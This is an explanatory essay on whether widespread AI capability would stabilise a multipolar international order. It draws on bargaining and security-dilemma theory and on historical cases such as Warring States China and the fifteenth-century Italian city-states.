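# Whether widely available AI capability stabilises or destabilises a multipolar order

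## Stability, violence and the number of powers

A multipolar order is an international system with three or more leading powers, while a bipolar order has two and a unipolar order has one. Scholars have argued for at least sixty years over which is the safest, and the spread of artificial intelligence (AI) adds to the debate. If many states and groups come to hold AI of similar strength, they may deter one another from attacking. They may instead fight more often, since more of them will have the means, or compete until one has conquered the rest. No such world has existed yet, so most of the evidence has to come from older systems of rival states, earlier weapons that spread, and the theories developed to explain them.

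Writers now cite ancient China as a precedent because a rule-based order decayed there, a new technology spread, and several states competed with no authority above them until one conquered the rest. In *Welcome To The New Warring States*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Huang likens the US-led order after 1945 to China's Spring and Autumn period (770 to 476 BC), when lords fought by ritual codes and deferred to a Zhou king who had little force of his own. Huang compares the United Nations to that king. The Warring States period followed and ended in 221 BC, when the state of Qin had conquered all six of its rivals. Huang argues that iron tools and weapons, mass-produced crossbows and large irrigation works had made the old rituals obsolete, and that AI is the "iron" of the present.

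Huang draws two conflicting forecasts from this. In one, states compete for a long time and the most adaptive political system wins, with a burst of new thought as in the age of Mencius and Han Feizi. In the other, a state whose AI is a generation ahead embeds its systems in other countries' infrastructure and governs them without using force, a condition Huang names "Pax Algorithmica". That would be a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to disarm or subdue all rivals. Huang's examples are a Chinese platform that gathers port and shipping data and an American firm's contract for a data platform in England's health service. Both show dependence on a foreign supplier, but this falls far short of a loss of sovereignty.

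The effect of widely available AI on stability depends heavily on whether "widely available" means equal access to models or comparable capability. An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter it. Publication gives everyone access, but comparable capability is harder to achieve because it also requires compute, the processing hardware and running time used to train or operate AI models. If two states download the same model, but one has enough chips to run a thousand copies at once and the other can run a hundred thousand, their working capacity differs a hundredfold despite their equal access.

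States may also hold different models. The capability lag is the time between a leader reaching a level of AI capability and a follower reaching it, and the same lag matters more when the field moves faster. A follower six months behind has about 71 per cent of the leader's capability if that capability doubles every year, and 25 per cent if it doubles every three months. States with the same technology may also differ in how well they use it. Iron spread among the warring states, yet Huang credits Qin's victory to the laws, administration and logistics that put its resources to use.

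### Stability and peace

System stability, in the narrow sense, means that the leading powers survive as independent actors and none absorbs the rest, whereas peace means little organised killing. A system of rival states can therefore remain stable for centuries despite frequent wars, and a system that has been peaceful for generations can still collapse.

The older literature often combines stability and peace in one concept. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, defined stability as the probability that a system keeps its essential characteristics, that no nation becomes dominant, that most members survive and that large-scale war does not occur. A great war that defeats a would-be conqueror helps meet the first three conditions but violates the fourth. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, use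 "stable" to mean durable, and they assign theories that link the balance of power with peace or war to a separate literature that explains a different outcome.

Balancing, which means arming or allying to stop another power from becoming dominant, should preserve a multipolar system. The core claim, which Kaufman and colleagues take from a review by the political scientist Jack Levy, is that no state achieves dominance because the other leading states resist any that threatens to. Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) founded neorealism, held that this had happened in every century we can examine. But the claim came from modern European history. Kaufman and colleagues examined eight cases from other places and times, including Assyria and early modern East Asia, and concluded that much of the received wisdom about balancing fails outside Europe.

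The alternative to balancing is that one power wins the contest. A hegemon is strong enough to set and enforce rules for the other powers in its system. It need not annex them, because there are degrees of hierarchy between anarchy (no authority above the states) and empire. Historians speak of a hegemonic peace when one power's dominance accounts for a low level of war. A conquest that leads to such a peace is a failure of system stability, but it may still save lives in the long run, or it may kill more people than decades of rivalry would have. Asking whether AI would "stabilise" a multipolar order therefore means asking both which powers would survive and how many people would die.

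### Measuring violence

How violent a system appears depends on what one counts. Counting wars is simplest, but it gives a border skirmish the same weight as a world war. Counting deaths corrects for that, but larger populations tend to lose more people in their wars, so deaths per head are a fairer comparison. Any of these figures may leave out civil wars, which makes hegemonic systems look more peaceful than they were, because fighting between a state and its neighbour counts as a rebellion once the state has absorbed that neighbour.

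We can follow two invented systems for a century each. One has 20 million people and several rival powers, and the other has 100 million people and a single dominant power.

| Measure over the century | Several powers | One dominant power | More violent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interstate wars | 30 | 3 | Several powers |
| Deaths in interstate wars | 600,000 | 1,000,000 | One dominant power |
| The same, as a share of population | 3% | 1% | Several powers |
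| Deaths in all wars, civil wars included | 700,000 | 5,000,000 | One dominant power |
| The same, as a share of population | 3.5% | 5% | One dominant power |

The ranking reverses three times between the top row and the bottom, so supporters of hegemony can cite the third row and supporters of rivalry the second. The last row comes closest to what people mean by peace, because it counts every victim and adjusts for population size. It shows 35 deaths a year per 100,000 people under several powers and 50 under one.

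Even that figure is uncertain, because premodern death tolls often rest on a chronicler's round numbers or on a fall in the census, and a census also falls when people flee or tax collectors lose track of them. Famine and disease can kill more people than battle, and historians differ on whether to include them. Great wars are also rare, so a period without one is weak evidence of stability. If catastrophic wars arrived at random, once a century on average, about 61 per cent of fifty-year stretches would contain none.

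### The number of powers

Deutsch and Singer made the classic case that a system with many powers is more stable. A system of n powers contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so two powers form one pair, five form 10 and seven form 21. Each pair can trade, ally and quarrel, and the resulting ties cut across one another. Two states that clash over a border may share a market or need each other against a third, which makes it harder for one quarrel to split the whole system into two camps.

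They also argued from the limits of a government's attention. They assumed that a government must give an opponent some minimum share of its foreign attention before it moves towards armed conflict. If attention is divided evenly, each of five powers gives a quarter of it to each of the others, and each of seven gives a sixth. With an illustrative minimum of 20 per cent, all five could be moving towards war with one another, but the seven could not. The weak point is the assumption that attention is divided evenly. A frightened government concentrates on the source of its fear, and a crisis can push one rival's share over any threshold, however many other powers there are.

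Deutsch and Singer were also less optimistic about multipolarity than their reputation suggests. In their model even multipolar systems destroy themselves in the long run, and they cited the historian Arnold Toynbee's discussion of the Italian city-states, whose number fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. They thought tight bipolar systems were worse, in both the short and the long run. They noted that their argument left out radical changes in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons. They hoped that a move from two powers to several would give the world some time in the 1960s, provided that governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons. The best-known case for many powers thus assumed that only a few states would have the most dangerous capability of its day.

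Waltz took the other side in *The Stability of a Bipolar World*, published the same year. He argued that the extra pairs create more chances of error. When there are only two powers, each knows where the danger lies and that nobody else will deal with it. Among five or seven, a government has to guess who will join whom, whether its allies will fight, and how much of the burden it can leave to others. An aggressor may guess that nobody will defend its victim. Waltz granted that two powers tend to overreact to each other, but he thought this the less dangerous mistake, since a misjudgement among many powers can bring on a general war.

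The same 21 pairs of powers are a source of stability in one argument and of instability in the other, and counting them does not show which effect is larger. That depends on whether the ties between powers give them real reasons to hold back, and on how well each power can judge the others' strength and intentions.

### War as a failed bargain

Miscalculation itself needs explaining, because governments can talk to each other. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they fail to reach a settlement without fighting. Both sides lose soldiers and money in a war, so they would do better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement it ends in.

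In Fearon's basic model, two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as the territory between them. A would win a war with probability p, the winner would take the whole prize, and fighting would cost the two sides c_A and c_B in the same units. War is therefore worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If a peaceful split gives A a share x and B the rest, both sides prefer peace whenever x lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. He calls this interval the bargaining range. With even odds and a cost of 0.1 to each side, both would prefer peace if A got between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize.

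The width of the range is the sum of the two costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The odds of winning determine only where the range lies. If A would win four times in five, the range runs from 0.7 to 0.9, so A gets more and B gets less, but they need not fight. In this model the distribution of power, whether equal or unequal, neither causes nor prevents war. The result requires a prize that the parties can divide and leaders who dislike gambling with their states. Fearon thinks both conditions usually hold. States can make a prize divisible by linking it to other issues or by paying each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

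Private information can prevent states from finding a settlement that both prefer to war. If each side is certain of winning, each expects a war to be worth 0.9 of the prize, and no split can give both that much. Honest disclosure should correct this, but a state that looks stronger gets better terms, so governments have a reason to exaggerate their strength and their rivals have a reason to doubt them. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders underrated the Japanese army. Japan could not correct them, because they would not have believed a bare assertion, and explaining how it meant to win would have endangered the plan.

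This gives Waltz's worry a stronger basis. Fearon includes the intentions of third states in what a government may privately know. In a system of seven powers, each pair has the intentions of five others to wonder about, while the pair in a bipolar system has no others of the same rank.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Bargains can also fail when both sides agree on every fact. In a commitment problem, a bargain that would avoid war fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it once it grows stronger. Suppose B's chance of winning a war is 0.5 today and will fall to 0.2 as A grows stronger. By fighting now, B gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. If B waits, a war will be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to it, and A will need to offer it no more than that. A would promise B 0.4 permanently to avoid a war today, but B knows that nothing will stop A from reopening the terms later.

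A might try to pay in advance, by letting B have the whole prize while B is still strong. Fearon allows for this in a longer version of the model. The states divide the prize afresh in each of an endless series of periods, and they value a share in the next period at a fraction δ of the same share now. A war costs each side once and settles the division for good. Even if A gives up everything in the first period, B will attack when

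δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

where p₁ is A's chance of winning now and p₂ its chance after the rise. With A's odds going from 0.5 to 0.8 and a cost of 0.1, the condition holds for any δ above about 0.64. At a δ of 0.9, war is worth 4.9 to B over all periods together. The most generous peace that A can credibly offer is worth 2.71: the whole prize once, and then 0.19 in every later period. (The later share is 0.19 and not 0.1 because a single war's cost weighs little against an endless stream.)

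If B's odds fell only to 0.45, peace would be worth 4.96 to B, and B would accept it. With the large drop, B's cost of war would have to rise from 0.1 to 4 before B preferred peace. A large, sudden shift in power is therefore dangerous where a small one is not, and only a very high cost of war offsets the danger.

B attacks here because it fears the peace it will have to accept, not because it fears that A will attack later. Fearon considers such preventive motives more common in practice than the wish to strike first. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who judged that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. This is one historian's sweeping judgment, and the model does not depend on it.

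### The security dilemma

States that want only safety can still frighten each other. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of how this happens. In a security dilemma, the measures one actor takes for its own safety make others less safe. A state that fears invasion buys tanks, its neighbour responds by buying more, and both end up poorer and no more secure. States can escape the dilemma by cooperating, which is more likely when being cheated would do a state little harm and when each side expects the other to show restraint.

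*The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later reappraisal of Jervis, sets out two variables that determine how severe the dilemma is. The first is the offence-defence balance, meaning the cost of attacking successfully relative to the cost of defending. Jervis expressed it as the amount a state must spend to offset each dollar its neighbour spends on forces that could attack. If that amount is less than a dollar, both states can feel safe at once. The second variable is whether an observer can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. A fortress is clearly defensive because it cannot be moved, but a tank division can be used to defend or to attack. Geography and technology affect both variables.

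States are least secure when attack is easier than defence and offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones, because they must then arm early and their arming looks like preparation for conquest. If attack is easier but the weapons look different, other states can see what an aggressor is buying and get some warning. If defence is easier but the weapons look the same, states remain suspicious of each other but can protect themselves with modest forces. States are safest when defence is easier and defensive weapons are clearly recognisable.

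Fearon objects that none of this yet explains a war, because two frightened and heavily armed states still have a bargaining range. In his model, offensive advantage matters when striking first changes the odds of winning. If A wins with probability p_f when it strikes first and p_s when B does, a peaceful split has to give each side at least what it could get by a surprise attack, so the range shrinks to the interval between p_f − c_A and p_s + c_B. With costs still at 0.1 each, a first strike that raises either side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.55 narrows the range to between 0.45 and 0.55. At 0.6 the range closes to a single point. Above 0.6 no split will hold without somebody to enforce it, even though both sides would still prefer many splits to war.

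He doubts that such extreme cases occur. European leaders in July 1914 overestimated the value of striking first, but they had been at peace with the same weapons until that summer. He expects a first-strike advantage to do harm by narrowing the bargaining range, which makes bluffing and bad information more likely to lead to war. He also warns against treating every "offensive" technology alike. A technology that only lets states attack with fewer resources narrows the range without creating a commitment problem. If a technology instead makes total victory or total defeat more likely, and stalemate rarer, it may even discourage war, because governments care most about surviving a war.

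## Warring States China, 656–221 BC

For more than four centuries after 656 BC, rival states in what is now China fought, allied with and copied one another under a Zhou king who could command none of them. Then Qin conquered the other six within a decade. Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), dates the system from 656 BC because Qi then led a northern alliance against Chu, the great power of the south, in the first war to involve most of the major powers. Waltz had cited the Warring States as evidence that freely competing states behave alike everywhere. Hui accepts that the Chinese system resembled Europe's in many ways, and asks why one state conquered the rest in China but not in Europe.

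Most of the early states were tiny. The one contemporary source for these centuries is the *Spring and Autumn Annals*, a terse chronicle from the small state of Lu. *Military Capacity in Spring and Autumn* (Brooks, 2010) counts 86 polities in the chronicle and finds that larger states had extinguished or absorbed 61 of them by 479 BC. No large state destroyed another in that time. Chu annexed the mid-sized states of Chen and Cai, but had to restore both when the northern states threatened it together.

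Leadership passed from one power to another. Jin checked Chu in 632 BC, and their two camps fought indecisively until they made peace in 546. In the south-east, Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, but Yue conquered Wu in 473. Three noble clans then divided Jin into Han, Wei and Zhao. The seven large states of the Warring States period were these three, Qin in the west, Chu in the south, Qi in the east and Yan in the north-east. Wei and then Qi came close to supremacy, but neither kept its position. Judged by the survival of its leading powers, the system had largely held for centuries when Qin ended it in nine years, conquering Han in 230, Zhao in 228, Wei in 225, Chu in 223, Yan in 222 and Qi in 221.

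### How the new methods spread

The early states fought with chariot armies that could raid a large state but not conquer it. Brooks describes small forces of landed warriors, each with a two-horse chariot, a driver, an archer and a few foot soldiers. When a warrior died, his son usually replaced him, so armies took years to recover from losses. After a disastrous defeat in 632 BC, Chu waited eight years before it fought beyond its borders again, and its force grew only from about 600 chariots to 1,000 in two centuries.

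Chariots were impractical in the river country of the south-east, so Wu and Yue fielded massed infantry. Eno (2010) recounts in *The Warring States Period (453-221)* that the northern states copied them. Peasants needed little training to use a pike or spear, so a ruler could raise and replace such an army quickly. Eno puts a large chariot-age army at ten or twenty thousand men and the later infantry armies in the hundreds of thousands.

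Armies of that size made the harvest a military resource. Iron tools helped increase it, as did the irrigation and flood-control works mentioned in Facts and Details' *Eastern Zhou, Spring and Autumn and Warring States Periods*. Eno credits better farming with much of the growth in the population from which rulers drew their infantry. Iron weapons probably mattered less than Huang's comparison implies, since the arms buried with the First Emperor's terracotta soldiers are mostly bronze.

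Men looking for office carried knowledge of government from state to state. Wei was new and exposed when Marquis Wen took the throne in the 440s BC, and he offered an audience and the chance of a high position to any talented man who came. Military strategists took up the offer, and by the early fourth century Wei was the strongest state in China. Duke Xiao of Qin, who came to power in 361, issued a similar invitation. It attracted Shang Yang, a nobleman from the minor state of Wey whose abilities an earlier ruler had ignored.

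Shang Yang governed Qin for about twenty years. His officials registered every family, bound households together in groups of five or ten, and punished the whole group when one member broke the law, so neighbours did much of the policing. The court divided the country into counties and took local government away from the hereditary nobles by sending out magistrates it could dismiss. It granted land to registered men, taxed what they grew and conscripted them. Soldiers could win land, honours and servants by victory, and faced torture or death for desertion. Hui cites one estimate that the state took nearly two-thirds of a household's output, although she notes that nobody has analysed the whole burden systematically.

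When Duke Xiao died in 338, his heir destroyed Shang Yang and his family but kept the reforms. Eno thinks the ancient histories exaggerate Shang Yang's achievements, and that another man would have reached the same result in time, since every large state was moving towards similar reforms.

Imitation seems to have rewarded the most thorough reformer rather than levelling the states. All seven could recruit the same advisers and study the same precedents. Qin modelled much of its programme on Wei's, and the states it later conquered had all tried some of the same reforms. They differed in how far they went, and Eno judges that Chu changed least and Qin most. To reform fully, a ruler had to take power from the hereditary nobles who were supposed to carry out his orders, and having a good example to copy did not make that easier.

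Imitation levelled the states for a long time, because no leader could stop others from copying its methods, and rivals overtook each leader in turn. Qin even gained from reforming late, since it could choose among measures that others had tested. But catching up takes time and resources. By 284 BC all of Qin's rivals except Zhao had suffered crushing defeats, which left them least able to reform when they had the most reason to.

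### Wars, battles and deaths

Hui counts wars in which at least one great power took part, while Brooks counts every military operation in the Lu chronicle. In *Ancient China in Transition* (1965), the historian Hsu Cho-yun worked from later and fuller narratives. The table gives the totals that writers usually quote from him.

| What the count covers | Years (BC) | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
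| Wars involving a great power | 656–357 | 161 | 0.54 |
| Wars involving a great power | 356–221 | 95 | 0.70 |
| Operations in the Lu chronicle | 722–481 | 500 | 2.06 |
| Wars in the later narratives | 722–464 | 1,211 | 4.7 |
| Wars in the later narratives | 463–222 | 468 | 1.9 |

Counts for roughly the same early centuries range from one war every two years to almost five a year. The counts also differ on the trend. Hsu found no war in 38 of the 259 years in the earlier period and 89 of the 242 years in the later one, a rise from 15 to 37 per cent. Part of that rise may come from gaps in the record. The *Zuo zhuan*, a long narrative commentary on the Lu chronicle, covers the earlier period, and Eno notes that nothing comparable exists for the later one.

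In Hui's count, wars were about 30 per cent more frequent from 356 BC onwards than before, and the wars Qin began account for all of the increase. Qin began 11 of the 161 earlier wars and 51 of the 95 later ones. Without the wars Qin began, the rate falls from 0.50 a year to 0.32. Her count misses some fighting, however, because she stops counting wars between states once they have lost great-power status.

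The strongest doubts about the early figures come from the Warring States Project at the University of Massachusetts, to which Brooks belongs. She argues that claims of large armies before 479 BC rest on much later texts, including the *Zuo zhuan*, whose writers projected fourth-century practices onto the past. The Project's *Outline of Text Chronology* treats most of the ancient texts as the work of successive writers over long periods. Brooks finds only 23 formal battles among the 500 operations in the chronicle written at the time. Most of the rest met no opposition, and she sees none as part of a sustained war.

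Brooks (2010), in *Evolution of the Ba "Hegemon" Theory*, also points out that the chronicle never mentions the "hegemons" to whom the Zhou kings supposedly delegated their power. Later writers may therefore have imagined much of Huang's orderly age of ritual. Brooks's argument is also limited, since a brief chronicle from one small state could easily leave out much that happened elsewhere.

Deaths are the worst-recorded part of this history. The most notorious figure is for Changping, where Qin defeated Zhao in 260 BC. Sima Qian, a court historian who wrote about 160 years later, reported that Zhao lost 450,000 men and that Qin's general killed some 400,000 of them after they had surrendered. Hui gives an estimate of about 20 million for the total population of the Warring States. On these figures, the campaign killed more than 2 per cent of that population.

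There are good reasons to doubt the reported toll. At a kilogram of grain a day, 450,000 men would eat 450 tonnes daily, and the armies faced each other for about two years. Qin rewarded victories, so its officers had a motive to overstate the number of dead. Zhao also later held its capital against Qin with help from Wei and Chu, which is hard to reconcile with the loss of so many soldiers. Brooks's work stops two centuries earlier, so it cannot settle the matter. Still, very large armies existed by 260 BC, and Eno accepts that one campaign could cause close to half a million casualties. The toll may have been enormous, but nobody can calculate a reliable death rate from the reported figure.

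### How a conqueror escapes the balance

Hui starts from balancing and the rising cost of expansion, two checks on conquest that realist scholars tend to treat as automatic. Expansion gets harder because an army weakens as it moves away from home and its government has to administer people who resent it. At some point another province takes more resources than it yields, and a state that keeps expanding ruins itself.

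In her account, neither check works unless governments make it work. Resisting a rising power is a burden, and each threatened state would like another to bear it. Some keep their distance or declare neutrality. Others give up territory to appease the aggressor, or join it for a share of the spoils. Each of these choices leaves the aggressor stronger and the next coalition weaker, so a small early advantage can grow.

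The aggressor can speed this up through divide-and-conquer diplomacy, which keeps its targets from uniting so that it fights them one at a time. It can also use ruthless stratagem, which for Hui includes deceit, bribery and the mass killing of beaten troops, to win ground more easily and prevent the losers from recovering. In 341 BC, for example, a Qin general who doubted he could beat Wei invited its commander to peace talks, seized him, and took territory with little fighting.

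Hui gives most weight to self-strengthening reform, by which she means raising soldiers, revenue and capable officials through the state's own administration. Reform weakens both checks, because it makes the reformer harder for a coalition to match and makes distant campaigns easier and conquered land more productive. A reformed state also has less need of allies, who would want a share of the gains and might defect. Qin also made distance less of an obstacle by taking nearby land first and using it as a forward base for the next campaign.

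In her account, a state that does all this can still fail, because the outcome depends on how both sides act. The same forces can produce either a lasting balance or universal conquest, which makes the theory hard to refute. Its claims about how particular coalitions failed are easier to check.

### One alliance and its undoing

An alliance against Qin was called *hezong*, a "vertical" or north–south league. Qin answered with *lianheng*, "horizontal" agreements that bound individual states to itself. Eno describes one such contest, which began in 321 BC, when Qin was turning western Wei into a protectorate under Qin's chief minister, who nominally served the Wei king. Alarmed, the king of Qi sent Lord Mengchang to Chu to propose an alliance. Two years later the old king of Wei died, and his successor ordered Qin to leave. Qi and Chu planned a joint campaign to support Wei and enlisted Han,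 Zhao and Yan, forming, at least on paper, a six-state alliance against Qin.

They attacked in 318. The kings of Chu and Qi each wanted the command, and when the other allies preferred Chu, Qi ended its active support. The remaining forces failed to break through the Hangu pass, one of the few entrances to Qin's mountain basin. Qin recovered its position in Wei and took land from Han. *Balancing in Ancient China*, by the political scientist Qi Haixia, gives a different account, in which Qi never took part and Chu and Yan joined without sending troops. That would leave only Wei, Han and Zhao to fight. In both accounts, the coalition lacked the army of Qi, one of the strongest states.

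Qin then used diplomacy to keep its strongest opponents apart. By 312 Chu and Qi were allies again, and according to Hui, Qin's king offered Chu 600 *li* of territory to abandon Qi (a *li* is about half a kilometre). Chu broke the alliance, but Qin handed over only 6 *li*. The furious king of Chu launched two badly planned campaigns of revenge. Qin won both, and Qi did not intervene. Chu lost 600 *li* of its own territory and two cities.

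When members of the old coalition later tried to revive it, Qin promised to return some of the land it had taken from Chu, and Chu changed sides again. Qi gave up and joined Qin and Chu in a three-power agreement in 302. The agreement collapsed soon afterwards, when a Chu prince held hostage in Qin killed a Qin nobleman and fled. Eno finds much fiction in the surviving biographies of the period's leading ministers. Details such as the 6 *li* may be embellished, but the repeated pattern of separate deals is more credible than any one anecdote.

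### Why coalitions broke Wei and Qi but not Qin

Wei was poorly placed for conquest because it stretched across the centre from Qin almost to Qi, and its armies had to hurry from one end to the other. When it attacked Zhao and then Han in the mid-fourth century, Qi intervened both times and defeated it. This balancing stopped Wei from dominating the other states. Eno adds that Chu helped save Wei in 340, fearing that Qi would upset the balance by destroying it.

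Qi made enemies by occupying Yan, whose king spent years preparing his revenge, and by continuing to expand, which frightened its other neighbours. In 284 Yan, Qin, Han, Zhao and Wei invaded together, and Yan sacked the capital. Qi regained its independence in 279 but never recovered its strength, and it stayed out of most later wars. Qi Haixia compares the state's earlier position with that of Britain, a first-class power on the edge of the mainland that might have held coalitions together. No state filled that role after 284.

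The war of 284 against Qi therefore left Qin as the strongest state and removed the state best able to lead a coalition against it. Qi had been the more obvious threat until about 288, and by the time Qin's intentions were unmistakable, the states with most to fear from Qin were already weak.

Qi Haixia adds an explanation based on the norms of the time. Governments tolerated the seizure of cities and even the conquest of medium-sized states, but considered it forbidden to annex a major state by force. The states of Wei and Qi broke this rule and faced determined coalitions, while Qin took land in pieces for most of its rise and faced half-hearted ones.

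Qi Haixia's own list of coalitions only partly supports this. All three coalitions against Wei and Qi succeeded, and in each case the target had tried to annex a large state. Four of the eight against Qin succeeded: one of the two that followed such an attempt, and three of the six that did not. The success rate against Qin was therefore the same whether or not it had broken the rule, though eight cases are very few. Hui also counts eight allied responses, but only three that defeated Qin. The successes were also very unequal, since the coalition of 284 wrecked Qi, while the victories over Qin only pushed it back.

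Fearon found that small shifts in power are less likely than large ones to provoke a preventive war, which suggests another reason why Qin's gradual expansion worked. Each city that Han or Wei gave up was a small loss compared with a war against Qin. But the losses added up, and each one strengthened Qin for its next demand.

Qin's targets also kept attacking one another. Hui finds that 27 of the 95 later wars were among the six, who often took land from a neighbour while it was busy with Qin. These many separate quarrels kept the six from uniting, whereas Deutsch and Singer expected such quarrels to restrain a multipolar system. Zhao, the one state that could still resist Qin after 284, accepted a peace in 279 that left Qin free to seize the western half of Chu before turning on Zhao in 262.

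Even after that, the other states could still form a better coalition. In 247 an alliance under a single Wei general beat Qin and drove it back to the Yellow River. Qin responded by bribing officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general meant to take the throne. The king dismissed him and the alliance dissolved. Hui thinks unification became more or less inevitable only then, although Qin had held about half the system's territory since 257.

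### European rulers who hired and borrowed

Hui argues that Europe's outcome was different because its first would-be conquerors mobilised for war in ways that weakened them. They paid middlemen for resources that the Chinese states learned to raise themselves.

| What the ruler needed | Self-strengthening reform | Self-weakening expedient |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | National conscription | Mercenary armies raised by contractors |
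| Money | Direct and indirect taxes, higher output | Loans, and taxes collected by private contractors |
| Able officials | Appointment on merit | Sale of public offices |

France and the Habsburgs, the leading rivals after 1494, relied on the expedients. Mercenaries were expensive and mutinied when their pay was late. Lenders who did not trust kings to repay them demanded control of future taxes, so each war left less revenue for the next. Men who had bought offices kept part of the money they handled, and a government could not take the offices back without paying large compensation. Hui calls the result a balance of relative weaknesses. The rivals could win battles, but they could seldom eliminate each other or profit from conquest.

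Revolutionary France broke with these habits. It introduced universal conscription, direct rule and a national tax system, and by 1810 Napoleon had come close to dominating Europe. Hui thinks the old weaknesses still hampered him. Allies supplied about half of the 600,000 men he took into Russia in 1812. Britain could use its wealth to lure these allies away, and they later deserted him. The king of Qin is supposed to have raised 600,000 men against Chu from his own subjects alone. France had perhaps 25 million people at the time, more than all the Warring States combined. The Qin figure deserves the same caution as the toll at Changping.

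Qi Haixia reports two objections. The sociologist Zhao Dingxin replies that Chinese rulers of the early Spring and Autumn period also used self-defeating methods, and he doubts that Europe's path weakened its states. Jørgen Møller attributes the difference to privileged groups in European society that were strong enough to restrain their rulers, while Chinese rulers faced no comparable resistance. Møller's point could be compatible with Hui's, since it may explain why European kings had to bargain with middlemen.

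British governments also borrowed heavily, but Hui classes their public credit as self-strengthening because it improved the state's ability to draw money from the population. This distinction is reasonable, but it becomes circular if a method counts as strengthening only when the state that used it won.

She rejects the claim that China's geography made conquest easier, pointing to the mountain ranges and great rivers between its states. She also doubts Gilpin's claim that Qin won because military technology had come to favour attack, since it would be odd if spears and crossbows favoured conquest while artillery favoured defence. The two cases differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, and nobody can rerun the contest, though researchers have had language models act out a version of it. But the comparison shows that the spread of military methods can end with one state conquering the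 rest or with several surviving.

### What conquest required

Armies could overrun a state without being able to keep it. When Qi invaded Yan, the population welcomed the Qi troops because they had come to remove an unpopular usurper. The troops then stayed to support a puppet king, and the resentment this caused led to the war of 284. After that war, Yan divided Qi into military districts and governed it for five years. In 279 the heir to Qi returned with an army and drove out the occupiers within days.

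Qin kept the territory it conquered because it could govern it. *War and Peace*, another text of the Warring States Project, describes the method as rule by centrally appointed officials in place of hereditary local lords. The conquered states' own reforms made this easier because they had created administrations that Qin could take over, whereas semi-independent lords would have had to be subdued estate by estate. The states Napoleon defeated had much less administration for him to take over.

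A conqueror also had to be able to use what he took. In ancient China this was mostly farmland and the people who worked it. Both remained in place when the ruler changed, so officials could soon tax the new province and conscript its men. Each conquest thus supplied revenue and soldiers for the next, provided that Qin could stop the losers from rebuilding. When Qin began the final wars in 236, Han and Wei had shrunk to the size of single prefectures, and Chu and Zhao had lost about half their land. Qin's strategist Li Si urged the king to finish quickly, before the others could recover and form another alliance. Qin used bribes as well as armies, and each state fought its last war alone.

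Expansion continued to grow more burdensome after Qin had conquered its last rival. The First Emperor pushed beyond the old frontiers on several sides, which required heavier taxes, military service and forced labour. Rebellions destroyed his dynasty by 206 BC, but the Han emperors who followed rebuilt a unified empire on the administration that Qin had left.

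## Italian city-states and the European states system, 1454–1815

Europe is the usual example of a multipolar system that avoided the kind of conquest Qin carried out, and many histories of its balance of power begin in Italy. In the mid-fifteenth century, the peninsula's five main powers were the duchy of Milan, the republics of Venice and Florence, the kingdom of Naples and the papal lands across the centre, with dozens of smaller cities and lordships between them. Milan and Venice had fought for decades, and by the early 1450s both were short of money. The Ottoman capture of Constantinople in 1453 gave every Italian government another reason to stop fighting.

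Milan and Venice made peace at Lodi on 9 April 1454. On 30 August they formed a league with Florence, and King Alfonso of Naples joined over the winter. The pope gave his blessing, and the members announced the league on 25 March 1455. They promised to defend one another's Italian territory, consult when war threatened and act together against any member that attacked another. EBSCO's *Peace of Lodi* puts Venice's share of the common force at 6,000 cavalry and 2,000 infantry.

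The historian Isabella Lazzarini traces these steps in a chapter of *Avant l'État*, a collection by Fedele, Lesaffer and Savy (2024). She sees the league, which older accounts treated as the birth of the balance of power, as one moment in an almost unbroken series of negotiations, with many local pacts before and after it. It was still the first treaty to bind all the main Italian powers and their allies at once, leaving out only the lords of Rimini and Faenza and the port city of Genoa.

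Lazzarini (2024), in *«Con l'uno pace, et con l'altro tregua, et con l'altro guerra»*, quotes Machiavelli's report that Alfonso refused to join the league until the others let him make war on all three of these exceptions. He soon sent a fleet against Genoa. The Genoese appealed to the league, but Milan sent 200 infantry and the other powers offered only sympathy. None of them would risk a quarrel with a strong neighbour to help a weak one. Genoa eventually put itself under the protection of the king of France, so the league's first failure brought a great outside power back into Italy.

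Six wars broke out among the Italian states between 1454 and 1494, each lasting about two years. In roughly three years out of four there was no serious fighting on the peninsula, and no army sacked a major town. Abulafia, in *Ferrante of Naples*, writes of a forty-year settlement that "supposedly" followed Lodi, and the doubt is fair if settlement means an end to war. Lazzarini argues that the alliances dispersed conflict and reduced its effects but did not end it. In 1475 the duke of Milan recommended the method to the duke of Burgundy, explaining that an Italian in a dispute with three opponents would try to make peace with one, a truce with another and war on the third.

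### Ambassadors and hired soldiers

Two institutions helped keep these wars small. One was the resident ambassador, who lived at a foreign court for months or years and wrote home constantly. Such ambassadors were very rare in 1440 but common throughout Italy by 1460. They reported each shift in alliances quickly enough for a threatened state to find partners, sometimes before an attack began. When the duke of Milan was murdered in 1476, the ambassadors conveyed the major powers' attitude so promptly that nobody tried to exploit the crisis.

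Better information of this kind made an attack by miscalculation less likely, but it did nothing to solve Fearon's commitment problem, and the courts' monitoring of each other kept suspicion high. Because every court was connected to every other, each war tended to draw in the whole peninsula, although the same contacts made it easier to negotiate an end.

The other institution was the hired army. Italian states fought largely through *condottieri*, captains who supplied troops under contract. By mid-century, most had settled into long service with one employer. A captain's living depended on his soldiers, so he had good reason to avoid bloody battles. Clough's *The Romagna campaign of 1494* describes cautious tactics that brought the soldiers more pay and less risk, and gave their employers time to agree terms. The Florentine diarist Landucci complained that Italians needed foreigners to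 teach them how to make war.

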